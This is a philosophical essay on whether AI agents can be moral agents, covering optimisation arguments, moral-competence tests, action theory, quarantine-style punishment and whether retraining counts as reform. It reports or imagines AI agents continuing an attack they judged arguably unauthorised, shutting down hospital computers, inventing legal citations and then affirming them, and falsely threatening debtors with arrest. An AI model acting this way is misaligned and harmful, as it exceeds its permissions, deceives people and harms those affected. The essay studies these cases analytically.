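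1. To respond to a norm as a norm, a system must treat some acts as forbidden and not merely as costly. It must also be able to stop when it is about to commit one, whatever it would gain by continuing.
2. A system that always maximises a single score can do neither. It converts every value into points and takes the option with the most.
3. Language models trained in this way are systems of that kind, because maximising an objective determines every change in their internal state.
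4. So these models can't respond to norms, and making them larger or training them further won't change this.

In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 points to a system, so the system will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma also describes the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said yes. Sarma thinks ChatGPT gave the kind of confident answer that people rate highly, and that it had no mechanism that could have blocked the answer for lack of evidence.

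The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which seems to confuse how a model came about with how it works. Training pushes a model towards high scores, but the finished model normally doesn't calculate a score when it answers. It uses its weights to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is, and software then picks one, often partly at random. The scores used in training help explain why the weights are as they are. Sarma still counts this process as maximisation, because the model's behaviour derives from that training.

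Sarma doesn't reason this way about people. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but Sarma describes people as "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", whose brains contain mechanisms that can override the pull of a reward. Selection shaped these mechanisms but doesn't govern them from moment to moment. Perhaps training can produce similar mechanisms in AI systems. We would have to examine particular models to find out whether it has, although the argument from the nature of optimisation was meant to settle the question without doing so.

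Sarma might point to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses to do. According to Sarma, they reveal that the refusal was only a strong preference, which gave way when the balance of rewards shifted. Jailbreaks do show that refusals can be fragile. But people also abandon their principles under pressure, and Sarma says they still have a capacity they are failing to use. Unless premise 3 is already established, one could say the same about the model.

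Premise 1 is also too demanding. A utilitarian who thinks we should always minimise total suffering puts every value on one scale, but we still think she can be blamed for things. Sarma adds that the signal to stop must not come from reasoning, since a faulty reasoner can't be trusted to detect its own faults, and compares responding to the signal to pulling one's hand off a hot stove. But people often refuse to do wrong only after thinking about it, and their refusals don't seem less moral for that.

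Sarma leaves open whether the argument applies to systems that combine an optimising core with other components. Adding a filter that blocks forbidden outputs wouldn't exempt a system from the argument, because the filter only controls the core from outside. But Chai and Railton note that recent agents often consist of several components, so the argument may not settle whether even some systems already in use can be responsible agents.

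### Tests of moral competence

The performance of these systems might settle whether they can respond to moral reasons, if their design doesn't. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a coherent judgment and noticing when information is missing. The first experiment used standard short ethical stories, and the models generally did better than the non-experts. The second used new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people.

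The second experiment is closer to real work, where nobody points out the moral problem in a set of invoices. Newer models may well do better on it, but the comparison is still a reason to distrust high scores on tests that point out the moral problem.

Tests like these provide evidence about judgmental capacity. If a model can't find the morally relevant fact in a story, it is unlikely to act on that fact at work. But a good score doesn't show that the model's judgments guide what it does. Someone who passes an ethics exam and then embezzles money is still responsible, because we assume he could have acted on what he knew. We can't simply assume this about a model. The agent that noted in July that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and continued anyway, would have done well on a written question about it.

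We also cannot rely on the reasons a model gives. Sarma cites research in which models wrote plausible reasoning for answers that the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards. A more informative test would give an agent a job and vary one morally relevant fact, such as whether the owner of a server has given permission, while also varying the wording. If the agent's conduct depended on the permission and not the wording across many unfamiliar cases, this would be some evidence that it was responding to a reason. Researchers could then look inside the model to see whether the permission made the difference.

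Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes an experiment in which Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. The models showed limited awareness of their internal states, but it was highly unreliable.

Fenoglio thinks that no test of behaviour could establish that a model has made a commitment. To be committed to something is to have a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. Ability alone doesn't give a system that position. This may explain why a chatbot's apology can seem empty even when the wording is perfect. But whether someone is a moral agent can't depend only on whether others treat her as one. Slaves are capable of moral judgment even if their society refuses to listen to them, and that capacity is part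 of why they have a claim to be heard. If capacities can support such a claim, evidence about them matters, even if it isn't sufficient. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

### Agents that are not moral agents

A bear that steals food from campers is an agent, as Formosa and colleagues point out, but nobody thinks it is blameworthy. On a middle view, AI agents are like the bear. We can explain what they do by their beliefs and goals, and guard against them, without thinking they are blameworthy.

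In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) defend a version of this view. They hold that agency comes in kinds and degrees, with no single sharp threshold separating agents from everything else. They argue that some AI systems are social agents because they respond to social norms and can change relationships and institutions, even if they lack the capacities or moral standing of an adult human.

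The comparison with the bear is imperfect because an AI agent can explain what is wrong with stealing, and it may refuse to steal and give that as its reason. We exempt the bear because we are confident that it lacks the relevant capacity, but we mostly don't know whether an AI agent has it. The middle view is therefore a sensible default for present systems, though better evidence could overturn it. An agent might also respond reliably to some moral reasons, such as those against lying, and hardly at all to others.

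Because not all agents are moral agents, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to be a moral agent or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. The weakness of present tests supports this objection, because developers can't show that a system meets the requirement when nobody knows how to tell a moral agent from a fluent imitation. For now, List's proposal would therefore depend almost entirely on finding someone to accept the liability.

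## Whether the agent disappears when action is described as events

Even someone who thinks AI agents are no more blameworthy than bears assumes that they are agents. But an engineer could describe everything an AI system does as a series of computations, and a physiologist could in principle describe a bear or a person in a similar way. If such a description is complete, it may seem to leave nothing for an agent to do.

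### The person as an arena

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel raised this worry about people in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). When we look at actions from outside, they seem to be part of the general flow of events and no longer seem to come from anybody.

David Velleman objected in 1992 that what he called the standard story of action leaves out the agent. Suppose Nora wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will let some in. On the standard story, her desire and belief cause an intention, and the intention causes her arm to move. Each step happens in Nora, but none seems to be something she does. Velleman complained that "the person serves merely as the arena for these events".

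Randolph Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, points out that Velleman, who complained that the agent disappears from the standard story, still accepted that the story describes real actions. Velleman thought it left out only the fullest kind of human action. To supply what was missing, he added another mental cause of the same general sort, a desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire does what we expect an agent to do when her motives compete, so Velleman counted it as "functionally identical" to the agent. He also thought that people could be morally responsible for actions that fell short of the fullest kind.

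### Ralph's decision

In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Derk Pereboom raises a narrower version of the worry against event-causal libertarianism. Libertarians in this debate think that we have free will and that we couldn't have it if earlier causes determined everything we do. *Event-causal* libertarians add that only events, such as someone's having a certain desire at a certain time, cause decisions, and that these events sometimes leave more than one decision possible.

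Pereboom uses an example from the philosopher Mark Balaguer. Ralph could stay in Mayberry, where he wants to marry Robbi Anna, or move to New York, where he hopes to play for the Giants and star on Broadway. His reasons on each side are equally strong, and he decides to move. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If event-causal libertarianism is true, only events play any part in causing Ralph's decision.
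2. The events before his decision made staying and moving equally likely, so they did not settle which he would choose.
3. So nothing settled it, and in particular Ralph did not.
4. Ralph deserves praise or blame for the decision only if he settled it.
5. So he deserves neither.

Pereboom uses "settling" a matter to mean determining which action occurs and making the difference to which one occurs. He says the agent disappears at the point where we expect her to settle the matter. The problem is easier to see when the chances are even, but it would also arise if they were 80 to 20. Velleman's extra desire to act on the best reasons doesn't help, because it favours neither place.

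Premise 4 uses a demanding notion of desert, on which someone deserves blame just because of what she did and what she knew about its moral status, whatever good might come of blaming her. The argument therefore doesn't apply to McGeer's defence of blame, which appeals to the effects of blaming people. It also doesn't apply if earlier events determined Ralph's decision, since those events would then have settled it. Pereboom is open to the broader claim that no theory built only from events can account for action, but he thinks the case for it is weaker. A determinist can say that evenly balanced choices hardly ever arise, and that when they do, people use something like a mental throw of the dice.

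### Water and sugar

Clarke replies that water still dissolves sugar even if this consists only of events involving the water causing changes in the sugar. Similarly, if events in Ralph's mind cause him to form an intention to move, Ralph may still be the one who decides.

Causation by things can't be reduced to causation by events just by saying that a thing causes a change if and only if some event involving that thing causes it. Clarke imagines a wizard who sees sugar in water and dissolves it by magic. The water's presence provoked him, so an event involving the water caused the sugar to dissolve, but the water didn't dissolve it. The same problem arises with people. If a waiter's wish to drop a tray makes him so nervous that it slips, his wish caused the fall, but he didn't drop the tray on purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can say, purely in terms of events, which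 causal routes count as acting. Clarke's point doesn't depend on settling this, because each particular action might still consist of events even if no general definition is available.

The reply establishes that describing action in terms of events doesn't by itself rule out agents that cause things, but not that agents consist of events. Clarke argues that to show something is missing, a disappearing agent argument must show that we need agents whose causing is *fundamental*, meaning that it doesn't consist in causing by anything else.

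Clarke thinks Pereboom hasn't shown that Ralph fails to settle whether he decides to move. Nothing settled this in advance, but Ralph's deciding settled it in the ordinary sense of the word. Pereboom grants that Ralph decided, so Ralph settled it. Clarke sees two ways to repair the argument. Pereboom could give "settle" a stronger sense in which only a fundamental agent can settle anything, but he would need to argue that free will requires settling in that sense. Or he could argue that if Ralph's causing something consists in events' causing it, then Ralph can settle only what those events settle. Clarke rejects this second argument because the events could have occurred without the decision, so they didn't settle whether Ralph would decide. But if deciding consists in those events' causing an intention, then Ralph's deciding did settle it, because once they had caused the intention, he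 had decided.

The other repair is to argue that event-causal theories can't account for decisions at all. Clarke thinks this would be hard. If things as well as events are fundamental causes everywhere, agents aren't special, and a "disappearing solvent objection" should work as well as the one about agents. If only events are fundamental causes everywhere else, the objector has to explain why agents are an exception.

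Pereboom answers that Clarke's sense of "settle" is legitimate but not the relevant one. Settling is a way of exercising control, and event-causal libertarians think that control consists in causing. A decision doesn't cause itself, and if we ask what caused Ralph to choose New York over Mayberry, we find only two evenly matched sets of desires and beliefs.

This seems a fair challenge to event-causal libertarians, although a fundamental agent might not help them. If another Ralph with exactly the same past stayed in Mayberry, the difference between the two would look like luck, and Clarke argues that it would do so even if each Ralph were a fundamental cause. Pereboom disagrees, but he doubts for a different reason that such free agents exist. If the laws of physics gave certain bodily movements a 32 per cent chance of happening, people's free choices could match that figure only by a wild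 coincidence. He concludes that we lack the free will that deserved blame requires, though he would let society restrain dangerous people much as it quarantines the sick.

Pereboom also says that his argument doesn't apply to agents whose causing is wholly made up of causation by events but doesn't reduce to it. So he and Clarke disagree about how much control Ralph has, but neither denies that Ralph decides.

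### Actions that are still going on

Both mostly talk about events, and some philosophers think this is part of the problem. The crossing of a road is an event with a beginning and an end, whereas crossing a road is a process, during which the person can speed up, stop for a bicycle or turn back. If she turns back halfway, she was crossing the road even though no crossing took place.

Bianchi (2024) examines arguments for treating actions as processes, one from the fact that actions can change and another from the fact that they can remain incomplete. Steward (2012) defends this view in *Actions as processes*. Hornsby (2012), in *Actions and Activity*, argues that we can properly understand human action only as process or activity. Steward (2016), in *Making the Agent Reappear*, distinguishes two versions of the disappearing agent problem and suggests that the process view can help with one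 of them.

In the standard story, a desire and a belief cause Nora's arm to move, and their role seems to be over by the time it does. But someone crossing a busy road has to keep watching the traffic and adjusting her pace until she reaches the other side. A description that left out this continuing control would leave out much of what she does.

Bianchi objects that the process view goes too far, because some actions are achievements. Winning a race, for example, happens at the finishing line, so a runner is never halfway through winning. He concludes that actions are sometimes processes and sometimes events. This seems right, but it doesn't bring back the worry that the agent disappears, since winning a race still requires running it.

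The view so far is about what people do, not what they are. Steward (2013), in *Processes, Continuants, and Individuals*, also denies that processes are continuants. Continuants are things, such as tables, that last through time without having earlier and later parts. So one can accept that actions are processes and still believe that the woman crossing the road is a different kind of thing from her crossing.

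### Agents that are processes

Process ontologists make the stronger claim that the woman is a process too. The philosophers of biology John Dupré and Anne Sophie Meincke defend this claim about organisms in general. A stone lasts if nothing disturbs it, but a cat lasts only while it keeps breathing, eating and repairing itself, and it replaces much of its matter along the way. On their view, the cat is this self-maintaining process.

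Mark Bickhard, who works on the philosophy of cognition, develops a similar idea in a chapter that Hakli and Seibt summarise in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*. Some processes keep themselves going, as a candle flame does by melting the wax it burns. Others do so *recursively*, changing what they do when conditions change, as a bacterium does when it swims away from a place with little food. Bickhard thinks norms in a basic sense begin with systems like these, because what happens inside them can help or hinder their survival.

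A process account can describe an agent as a process that regulates some of its own stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports accounts of persons like this, on which a self is more than a sequence of momentary states because the whole process influences which experiences and actions become part of it. For instance, when a woman training for a marathon leaves a party early, her leaving is one of the many small acts that make up the training, and the training as a whole explains why she left. Such accounts give the person a larger role than the Buddhist and Parfitian views, which explain her by the connections between her states.

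The process philosopher Johanna Seibt applies this approach to robots, to describe how people interact with them without assuming that the robots have beliefs and intentions. She divides an interaction such as a greeting into component processes. A robot may fully carry out each component, or simulate it in one of five ways, which she calls replicating, imitating, mimicking, displaying and approximating. If a greeting has four components (noticing someone, recognising her, turning towards her and wishing her well), each with at least six possibilities, there are at least 1,296 combinations for the robot's part alone. A robot might really turn towards a visitor but only approximate recognising her.

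This allows finer distinctions than asking whether the robot greeted her, and it still leaves room for agents. Seibt distinguishes agents proper, which are conscious living things that can act on intentions, from things whose behaviour only resembles action. She also argues that calling something a person is more like making a promise than describing it, because the speaker takes on commitments. Someone can pretend that a stick is a horse, but a person who only pretends to make a commitment hasn't made one. A detailed account of what a robot does could help people decide whether to treat it as a person, but they would still have to make the decision.

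*Actions and Agents* (Bracken, 2013) seems to leave much less room for agents. Bracken, a theologian who wants to make sense of divine influence on nature, says that an agent is the "ongoing effect or by-product" of actions, not their prior cause, as is usually thought. He argues that we perceive only actions and infer that somebody performs them.

Agents may be causes even if we only infer that they exist. A doctor infers a virus from a patient's fever, and the virus may well have caused it. The claim that agents are by-products of action is more troubling. If a man becomes an agent only as a result of telling a lie, he wasn't yet an agent when he told it and so can't be responsible for it. But each lie may also make him a more practised liar, and the agent formed by his earlier lies can be the source of the next one.

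Bracken borrows the idea of a "society" from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, for whom it is a lasting pattern among momentary events. Bracken says that a society has a kind of agency because the pattern limits what its members do next, while their activity gradually changes the pattern. On this reading, agents are both products of earlier actions and partial sources of later ones. The earliest actions would still have no agent behind them, but that may also be true of what newborn babies do.

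### One booking at three levels

One can also keep agents in an account of action without deciding whether they are substances or processes. Dennett distinguished three stances people can take to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, they use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, they assume it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, they ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to do what makes sense given that.

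Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every physical movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but who never thought of him as believing or wanting anything. They would still miss something real, namely that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market.

List similarly argues that agents exist at a higher level of description than brain cells. Many different physical states can realise the same beliefs and goals. Some of these states may lead to one action and some to another, so List thinks a person can have more than one option at the level of agency even if physics determines every movement. Pereboom could object that the physical details then settle which option the person takes.

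To see what the levels add, suppose a visiting speaker has to arrive by noon. Amira, an office assistant, books her on the 9.15 train. In another office, an AI agent with the same instructions books the same train for another speaker.

At the level of computation, signals pass between Amira's brain cells and on to her fingers. The AI system calculates one piece of text after another. With a complete description at this level, we could in principle predict every detail of both bookings. This level also best explains some mistakes. Amira may mistype the date because she has hardly slept, and the AI system may miss the deadline because the conversation has become too long for it to process at once. But we could not learn from this level alone that Amira's phone call and the system's web request are two ways of doing the same thing.

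Amira and the system follow the same plan: search the timetable, choose a train, pay and send the ticket. At this level of description, we can predict the order of the steps and where they will stop. If the office's card has expired, both bookings will fail at payment, however different the computations behind them are. We can't predict from the plan alone what Amira or the system will do next.

Suppose a person and an AI system are each arranging a speaker's journey to a talk. Describing them as agents helps us predict what they would do if circumstances changed. If each wants the speaker to arrive by noon and believes the 9.15 train will get her there, we can expect both to look for another train or a coach when the railway cancels the 9.15. If the organisers cancel the talk, we can expect both to stop, although every step of the plan would still work. We can also ask whether either would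 take the last wheelchair space for a speaker who doesn't need it. Any effect of a moral reason would be visible in that choice, and someone who saw only a list of steps might not think to look for it.

We can be fairly confident of these predictions about Amira, but we have to test them on the AI system. If it regularly buys tickets for cancelled talks, then describing it as wanting the speaker to arrive on time gives the wrong predictions, and its behaviour may be better explained as following a plan. So describing something as an agent is more than a choice of vocabulary, because the description has to help us predict what the thing does. Supposing that the 9.15 train wants to be punctual, for example, doesn't help us predict when it will arrive.

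### Reducing agents and eliminating them

Agents that are reduced to processes still exist, just as nations exist although they consist of people living together, whereas eliminating agents means saying that they never existed, as we say of witches. A complete description in terms of events or computations doesn't establish which view is right. Someone who wants to eliminate agents must also show that talk of agents is false or explains nothing. Dupré, Meincke and Seibt don't attempt this, and Bracken's by-products still do things. The philosopher Henri Bergson came closer when he wrote that there are changes but no things that change, but this leaves open whether some of the changes regulate themselves, as a bacterium does.

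In *Personhood Amidst Process*, Gilbert (2026) warns that reducing a person to parts is itself dangerous, because people who identify someone's useful parts are close to using her. This fear is reasonable when employers see workers only as labor, but a doctor who believes that her patient consists entirely of living cells can still ask for his consent, and he can still refuse. Gilbert also says that process philosophy has virtually no moral philosophy. If so, we can use it to describe the patient as a self-regulating process, but we need a separate moral theory to work out what the doctor owes him.

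A reduced agent can still understand a demand and comply with it, so reduction doesn't make it senseless to blame people, though Pereboom's doubts about whether they deserve to suffer for what they did would remain. A full account of the calculations made by the AI agents of July 2026 wouldn't show that they were not agents, just as a full account of Ralph's brain wouldn't show that he never decided to move. But an account of the AI agents' calculations would count against their agency if it showed that nothing in them represented the scorer, or that their representations made no difference to what they did.

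## Which parts of accountability need an agent

People respond to harm in several ways, and these responses don't all need the same kind of target. Suppose investigators found that the AI agents of July 2026 had no internal representation of the scorer or of anything else. Resenting the agents would then make little sense, but OpenAI would still have had good reason to switch them off.

| Response | What its target needs | Must the target be an agent? |
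|---|---|---|
| Resentment | Understanding of moral demands at the time of the act | Yes, a moral agent |
| Demand for reasons | Understanding now, and enough continuity with the act to explain it | Yes, a moral agent |
| Punishment as desert | Understanding at the time of the act, continuity until the punishment, and something to lose | Yes, a moral agent |
| Punishment as deterrence | Sensitivity to incentives, and enough continuity to connect the penalty with the act | Yes, but not a moral agent |
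| Confinement | A continuing danger that barriers can reduce | No |
| Compensation | Assets, or a link to someone else who has them | No |
| Redesign | A causal role in the harm, and parts that people can change | No |

The entries for resentment and desert assume that a target must be able to understand a moral demand, which some philosophers deny. Deterrence does not require this understanding. A dog that has touched an electric fence will keep away from it without any idea that trespassing is wrong.

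People also punish one person to deter others, which can work even if that person has done nothing. Caruso, in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, reports Pereboom's objection that if the police can't catch a murderer, framing an innocent person might deter other potential murderers. This kind of deterrence needs an audience of agents, who must hear of the penalty and want to avoid it.

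Compensation doesn't need an agent, since a dead man's estate can pay his debts. Caruso and Pereboom argue in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that people can be civilly liable even if no one deserves blame. Victims have a right to restitution if someone's negligence caused their loss, and strict liability doesn't require even negligence.

### The quarantine model

Pereboom and the philosopher Gregg Caruso deny that anyone deserves to suffer just for having knowingly done wrong. They therefore reject punishment based on desert and have developed the most detailed account of what could replace it.

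We think the authorities may sometimes quarantine people who carry a dangerous disease, even if they are not to blame for catching it, because other people have a right to protect themselves. Pereboom argues that the same right allows the authorities to detain a dangerous criminal, even if nobody ever deserves punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* stresses that this argument rests on self-defence and not on the best overall results, so it gives the state no reason to frame an innocent person, who threatens nobody.

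The quarantine comparison also limits what the state may do to dangerous people. We don't quarantine people with colds, and Caruso thinks ignoring a stop sign is similarly minor, so we could justify a modest fine at most. Just as doctors should try to cure the people they quarantine, prisons should try to rehabilitate the people they hold. If someone can't be rehabilitated and must be held indefinitely, nobody may make his life more miserable than safety requires. Caruso concludes that American prisons should immediately stop keeping people alone for 23 or 24 hours a day in cells of about 80 square feet.

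He adds that quarantine is needed only when public health has failed, so the main task is to prevent crime. He cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of prison inmates have a serious mental illness, and he would rather treat such people before they offend.

Critics say that only what offenders deserve can limit how harshly the state treats them. Caruso answers that the danger they pose sets a limit too. But how dangerous someone is doesn't always match how serious their crime was. A woman who poisoned her husband for his money, and has no other rich relatives, may be less dangerous than a habitual car thief. If the state let her go because she was harmless, other people might conclude that they could get away with one murder.

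Pereboom can partly meet this worry because, in *Crime Protection and Compassion* (2021), he also accepts limited general deterrence. It is less clear that self-defence supports such deterrence. *Deterrence and Self-Defence* points out that containment may be the only protection from someone who is already dangerous, whereas governments have many fairly harmless ways to stop people from turning to crime. Detaining the poisoner to deter others would then be hard to describe as a last resort.

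### Quarantine without an agent, protest with one

A health officer can quarantine a flock of infected ducks or a crate of fruit for the same reason that she quarantines a person. The argument from self-defence doesn't require its target to have goals or to understand what it has done. The duties to cure and to avoid unnecessary misery apply only to a being whose life can go well or badly, whether or not it is an agent, so they apply to the ducks but not to the fruit.

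Pereboom and Caruso don't want to deal with offenders only in this way. Pereboom's chapter *The Stance of Moral Protest* describes a kind of blame that doesn't assume anyone deserves pain. It is meant to help the wrongdoer become better, repair relationships, protect people and restore the integrity of victims. According to *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, it may consist of asking the wrongdoer to explain his reasoning, telling him that what he did was wrong, and asking him to try to get rid of his disposition to do it. He may feel painful regret as a result, but he needn't think he deserves the pain.

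Protest must be directed at a moral agent. In *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons* (Caruso 2023), protest is meant to change the wrongdoer by getting him to recognise moral reasons to change, so it is appropriate only if he can respond to reasons. Pereboom and Caruso therefore give up resentment but keep something close to what Watson and Darwall meant by a demand. Their account shows that one can reject desert and still regard wrongdoers as people one can address.

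### Two objections

Quarantine detains people who have harmed nobody. McCormick (2023), in *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, asks why the state shouldn't also detain anyone it has good reason to think will become violent. The natural reason is that such people are innocent, but she argues that if nobody deserves blame, then everybody is innocent, including those who have already committed violent crimes.

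Caruso replies that "innocent" can also mean not having committed the crime. If Fred shot Bertrand, Sally is innocent of the shooting in this sense, and a court can establish this without asking what anyone deserves. This explains why the state may not detain Sally for Fred's crime, but not why it may not detain her for a crime she is likely to commit next year.

Caruso gives several practical reasons against detaining people who haven't offended. Screening people for violent tendencies is invasive and often picks out harmless people, and governments would probably misuse the power to detain them. He also borrows a "presumption of harmlessness" from Jean Floud and Warren Young, which protects people who haven't offended much as the presumption of innocence protects people no court has convicted. He would make an exception for a man who has involuntarily taken a drug that makes it virtually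 certain he will murder someone within the week. Caruso says that near-certainty alone doesn't justify detaining the man, and that it also matters that the drug has destroyed his ability to respond to reasons. If he still had that ability, others should reason with him and leave him free to listen or not.

Cheap, accurate screening would greatly weaken the practical reasons but not the point that people can respond to reasons, so that point is the better reply. But it fits awkwardly with the comparison to disease, because we quarantine infectious people even though most of them can respond to reasons. Perhaps the difference is that a person can decide not to attack anyone but can't decide not to be infectious. If so, people's agency protects them from being locked up before they have attacked anyone.

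Caruso's model may also seem to treat adults as hazards, which would mean taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward them. McGeer makes a similar complaint about Strawson's optimists, who hold that only rational agents are fit for praise and blame but then recommend managing them with rewards and penalties. Caruso can answer that protest addresses offenders as people who reason, and he wants rehabilitation to engage their capacity to govern themselves wherever they have it.

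McCormick doubts this would work for psychopaths. Respecting someone's dignity includes respecting his choices about his own mind, and he has no real choice about therapy if the alternative is a lifetime in detention. Caruso says he wouldn't detain anyone merely for having the diagnosis. He also compares the state to a school, which isn't allowed to force a disruptive child to take medication but may expel him if his behaviour doesn't improve. The comparison doesn't help much, because an expelled child can usually go to another school. It would be better to admit that any system that confines dangerous people puts pressure on them to change, and that prisons justified by desert do too.

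McCormick is also concerned about victims. In her example, a student, Brock, sexually assaults another student, Aaliyah. He spends a year in a pleasant prison with tennis and a private beach, then returns to the same small college and the same classes. Caruso replies that the state could hold Brock for longer if he was still dangerous and could ban him from the college afterwards. He cites a study of 53 campuses that attributed more than 87 per cent of alcohol-involved sexual assaults to repeat offenders. This is a good answer if Brock is still dangerous, but if he isn't, quarantine offers Aaliyah very little, and she has to rely on protest, which at least aims to restore her standing. Whether that would be enough for her depends partly on what kind of society people want. *The Neuroscientific Non-Challenge to Meaning, Morals, and Purpose* argues that a society without desert would be undesirable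 even if we could achieve it.

### A hacker, a flood and an AI system

Suppose a hospital loses the use of its computers for a day. In one case a man hacked them for fun, in another a river flooded the server room, and in the third an AI agent shut them down while pursuing an unrelated task.

All seven responses are at least possible with the hacker. Patients can resent him and ask what he was thinking. A court can fine or imprison him, because he deserves it or to discourage him from doing it again, and can make him pay for the damage. The hospital can easily redesign its security by changing its passwords, but redesigning the hacker himself would be much more troubling.

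The first four responses don't suit the flood. The hospital can still confine the river behind a wall, move the servers upstairs, and claim the cost from an insurer. No one has a duty to the river to choose the least restrictive wall, although people downstream may object to where the wall diverts the water.

The company that runs the AI agent can cut off its internet access or withdraw it. Danger is enough to justify these responses, so the company doesn't first have to decide whether the system is an agent. If the system has no welfare, only its users have grounds to complain that the restrictions go too far. The system also isn't presumed harmless. Developers test AI systems before releasing them and hold some back because of what they might do. Caruso would forbid the state to treat competent adults this way. If an AI system did respond to moral reasons as competent adults do, his argument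 for leaving people at liberty would seem to apply to it, and holding it back would start to look like preventive detention.

The other responses are less straightforward. The system has no money, so somebody else must pay the hospital. A penalty would probably come too late for a system that ran as briefly as the July agents, and the hospital can't rely on any reasons the system gives. Caruso and Pereboom call an AI system that finds and detonates landmines "responsible" for doing so, but only in the sense that this is its job, as inspecting bridges is a bridge inspector's job.

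### Whether retraining is reform or repair

The company might also retrain the model behind the agent so that it leaves hospitals alone. This could resemble a prison reforming a burglar or a garage repairing faulty brakes. A person reforms when he sees a reason to change and changes because of it, whereas in a repair someone else alters the thing, and its own view, if it has one, plays no part.

Ordinary retraining looks like repair, because it can work without the model's accepting that shutting down hospitals is wrong.

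There is a human parallel in what Shaw calls "neurointerventions", which act directly on an offender's brain to rehabilitate him. If doctors gave a violent man, without his agreement, a drug that removed his aggressive urges, he might become a better neighbour, but we would hesitate to say he had reformed. We would hesitate less if he had come to regret his violence and asked for the drug.

The line between repair and reform isn't always sharp, as in the training of small children. Repair can also make reform possible. Caruso wants treatment to restore the ability to respond to reasons in offenders who have lost it, and medicine that ends a man's delusions may let him see for the first time what he did. Retraining might similarly give a model an ability it never had, to respond to moral reasons. That retraining would still be repair, but later changes to the model might be reform.

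Developers could look for reform by varying the reasons they give a model. Suppose they retrain it with an explanation of why hospitals need their computers, and its behaviour improves. They could then retrain another copy in the same way but with an irrelevant explanation, such as that hospitals have blue doors. If both copies improve equally in new situations, the reason probably made no difference. If only the copy given the good reason improves, that would be some evidence of reform, though the good explanation might just contain more useful information. Developers normally retrain models to make their behaviour safer and have little need for such a test, so for now it is reasonable to regard retraining as repair.

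Fixing a car's brakes raises no question of consent, but if an AI system were a moral agent, McCormick's worry about forced therapy would apply to it, most strongly to retraining that bypassed its judgment.

### Who does the confining

Confinement, compensation and redesign don't need an agent as their target, but somebody has to decide on them. Pereboom and Caruso's limits on quarantine are instructions to people such as judges and prison governors, who could ignore them. A governor who keeps a harmless man in solitary confinement has failed in a duty, and it makes sense to tell the governor so.

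A theory on which there are no agents, such as Goodman's hard determinism, seems unable to say this. Repetti (2012) notes in *Buddhist Hard Determinism* that such a view fits well with judging actions by their consequences and with conditioning people to behave better. So Goodman could say that it would be good if the prisoner left solitary confinement. It is harder for him to say that the governor owes the prisoner release if neither of them is a responsible agent.

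He might reply that advice is also a cause. Saying "you ought to let him out" may lead to the door opening, even if there is ultimately nobody who takes the advice. Pereboom has a similar view of "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that telling someone she ought to do something is a way of judging it good and recommending it to her, and that the recommendation may help to motivate her. But Pereboom makes the recommendation to an agent, who can consider it. If advice were only a cause, persuading the governor would differ from drugging him only in its results.

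Pereboom can keep this difference because he never denies that agents exist. He thinks that even in a deterministic world, someone can settle what she does if her reasons cause her action and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. A governor can meet that condition, and so can most prisoners. Siderits can also keep the difference by saying that governors are real at the conventional level, but then prisoners are real at that level too. Nobody can consistently excuse the prisoner because he is only a stream of events and then tell the governor what his duties are, since the governor is a stream of events in the same sense. Exempting only the prisoner would require showing that he lacks some ability the governor has.

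A response doesn't always need an agent to carry it out. A flood barrier can close automatically when the water rises, and software can cut off an AI system that behaves strangely. But if the barrier stays open and the town floods, people ask who was supposed to maintain it rather than blaming the barrier.

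## Which thing would be the AI agent

When an AI agent has shut down a hospital's computers, the company that runs it can end one run of the program, change its instructions or retrain the underlying model. But the agent itself can be held responsible for the shutdown only if something counts as the thing that acted, and a run, a set of instructions and a model are different things.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They call this the individuation problem. Even someone who regards AI minds as a useful fiction has to decide how many minds the fiction includes.

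Suppose a debt-collection firm runs a thousand copies of one model, each messaging a different debtor. All are instructed to recover as much money as possible by the end of the month, and they share a file in which they note what works. Forty copies falsely tell debtors that the police are coming to arrest them. Long arguments have drawn thirty of these copies into a bullying character. The other ten stay polite and take the idea from the shared file.

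### Weights, machines and conversations

The agent could be the trained model, meaning its weights and the design that determines how they process text. All thousand collectors have the same weights, which presumably contain whatever makes them ready to threaten people. But weights do nothing until somebody runs them. They also don't change during a conversation, so they hold no record that a debtor has paid. And the same weights produced 960 conversations without threats. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the agent for reasons like these.

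A program running on a particular machine at least does something in a definite place, but that place has little to do with the conversation. A service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one machine can handle many conversations at once. If the firm switched off the machine that produced a threat, it might cut off several polite collectors while the one that made the threat continued on another machine.

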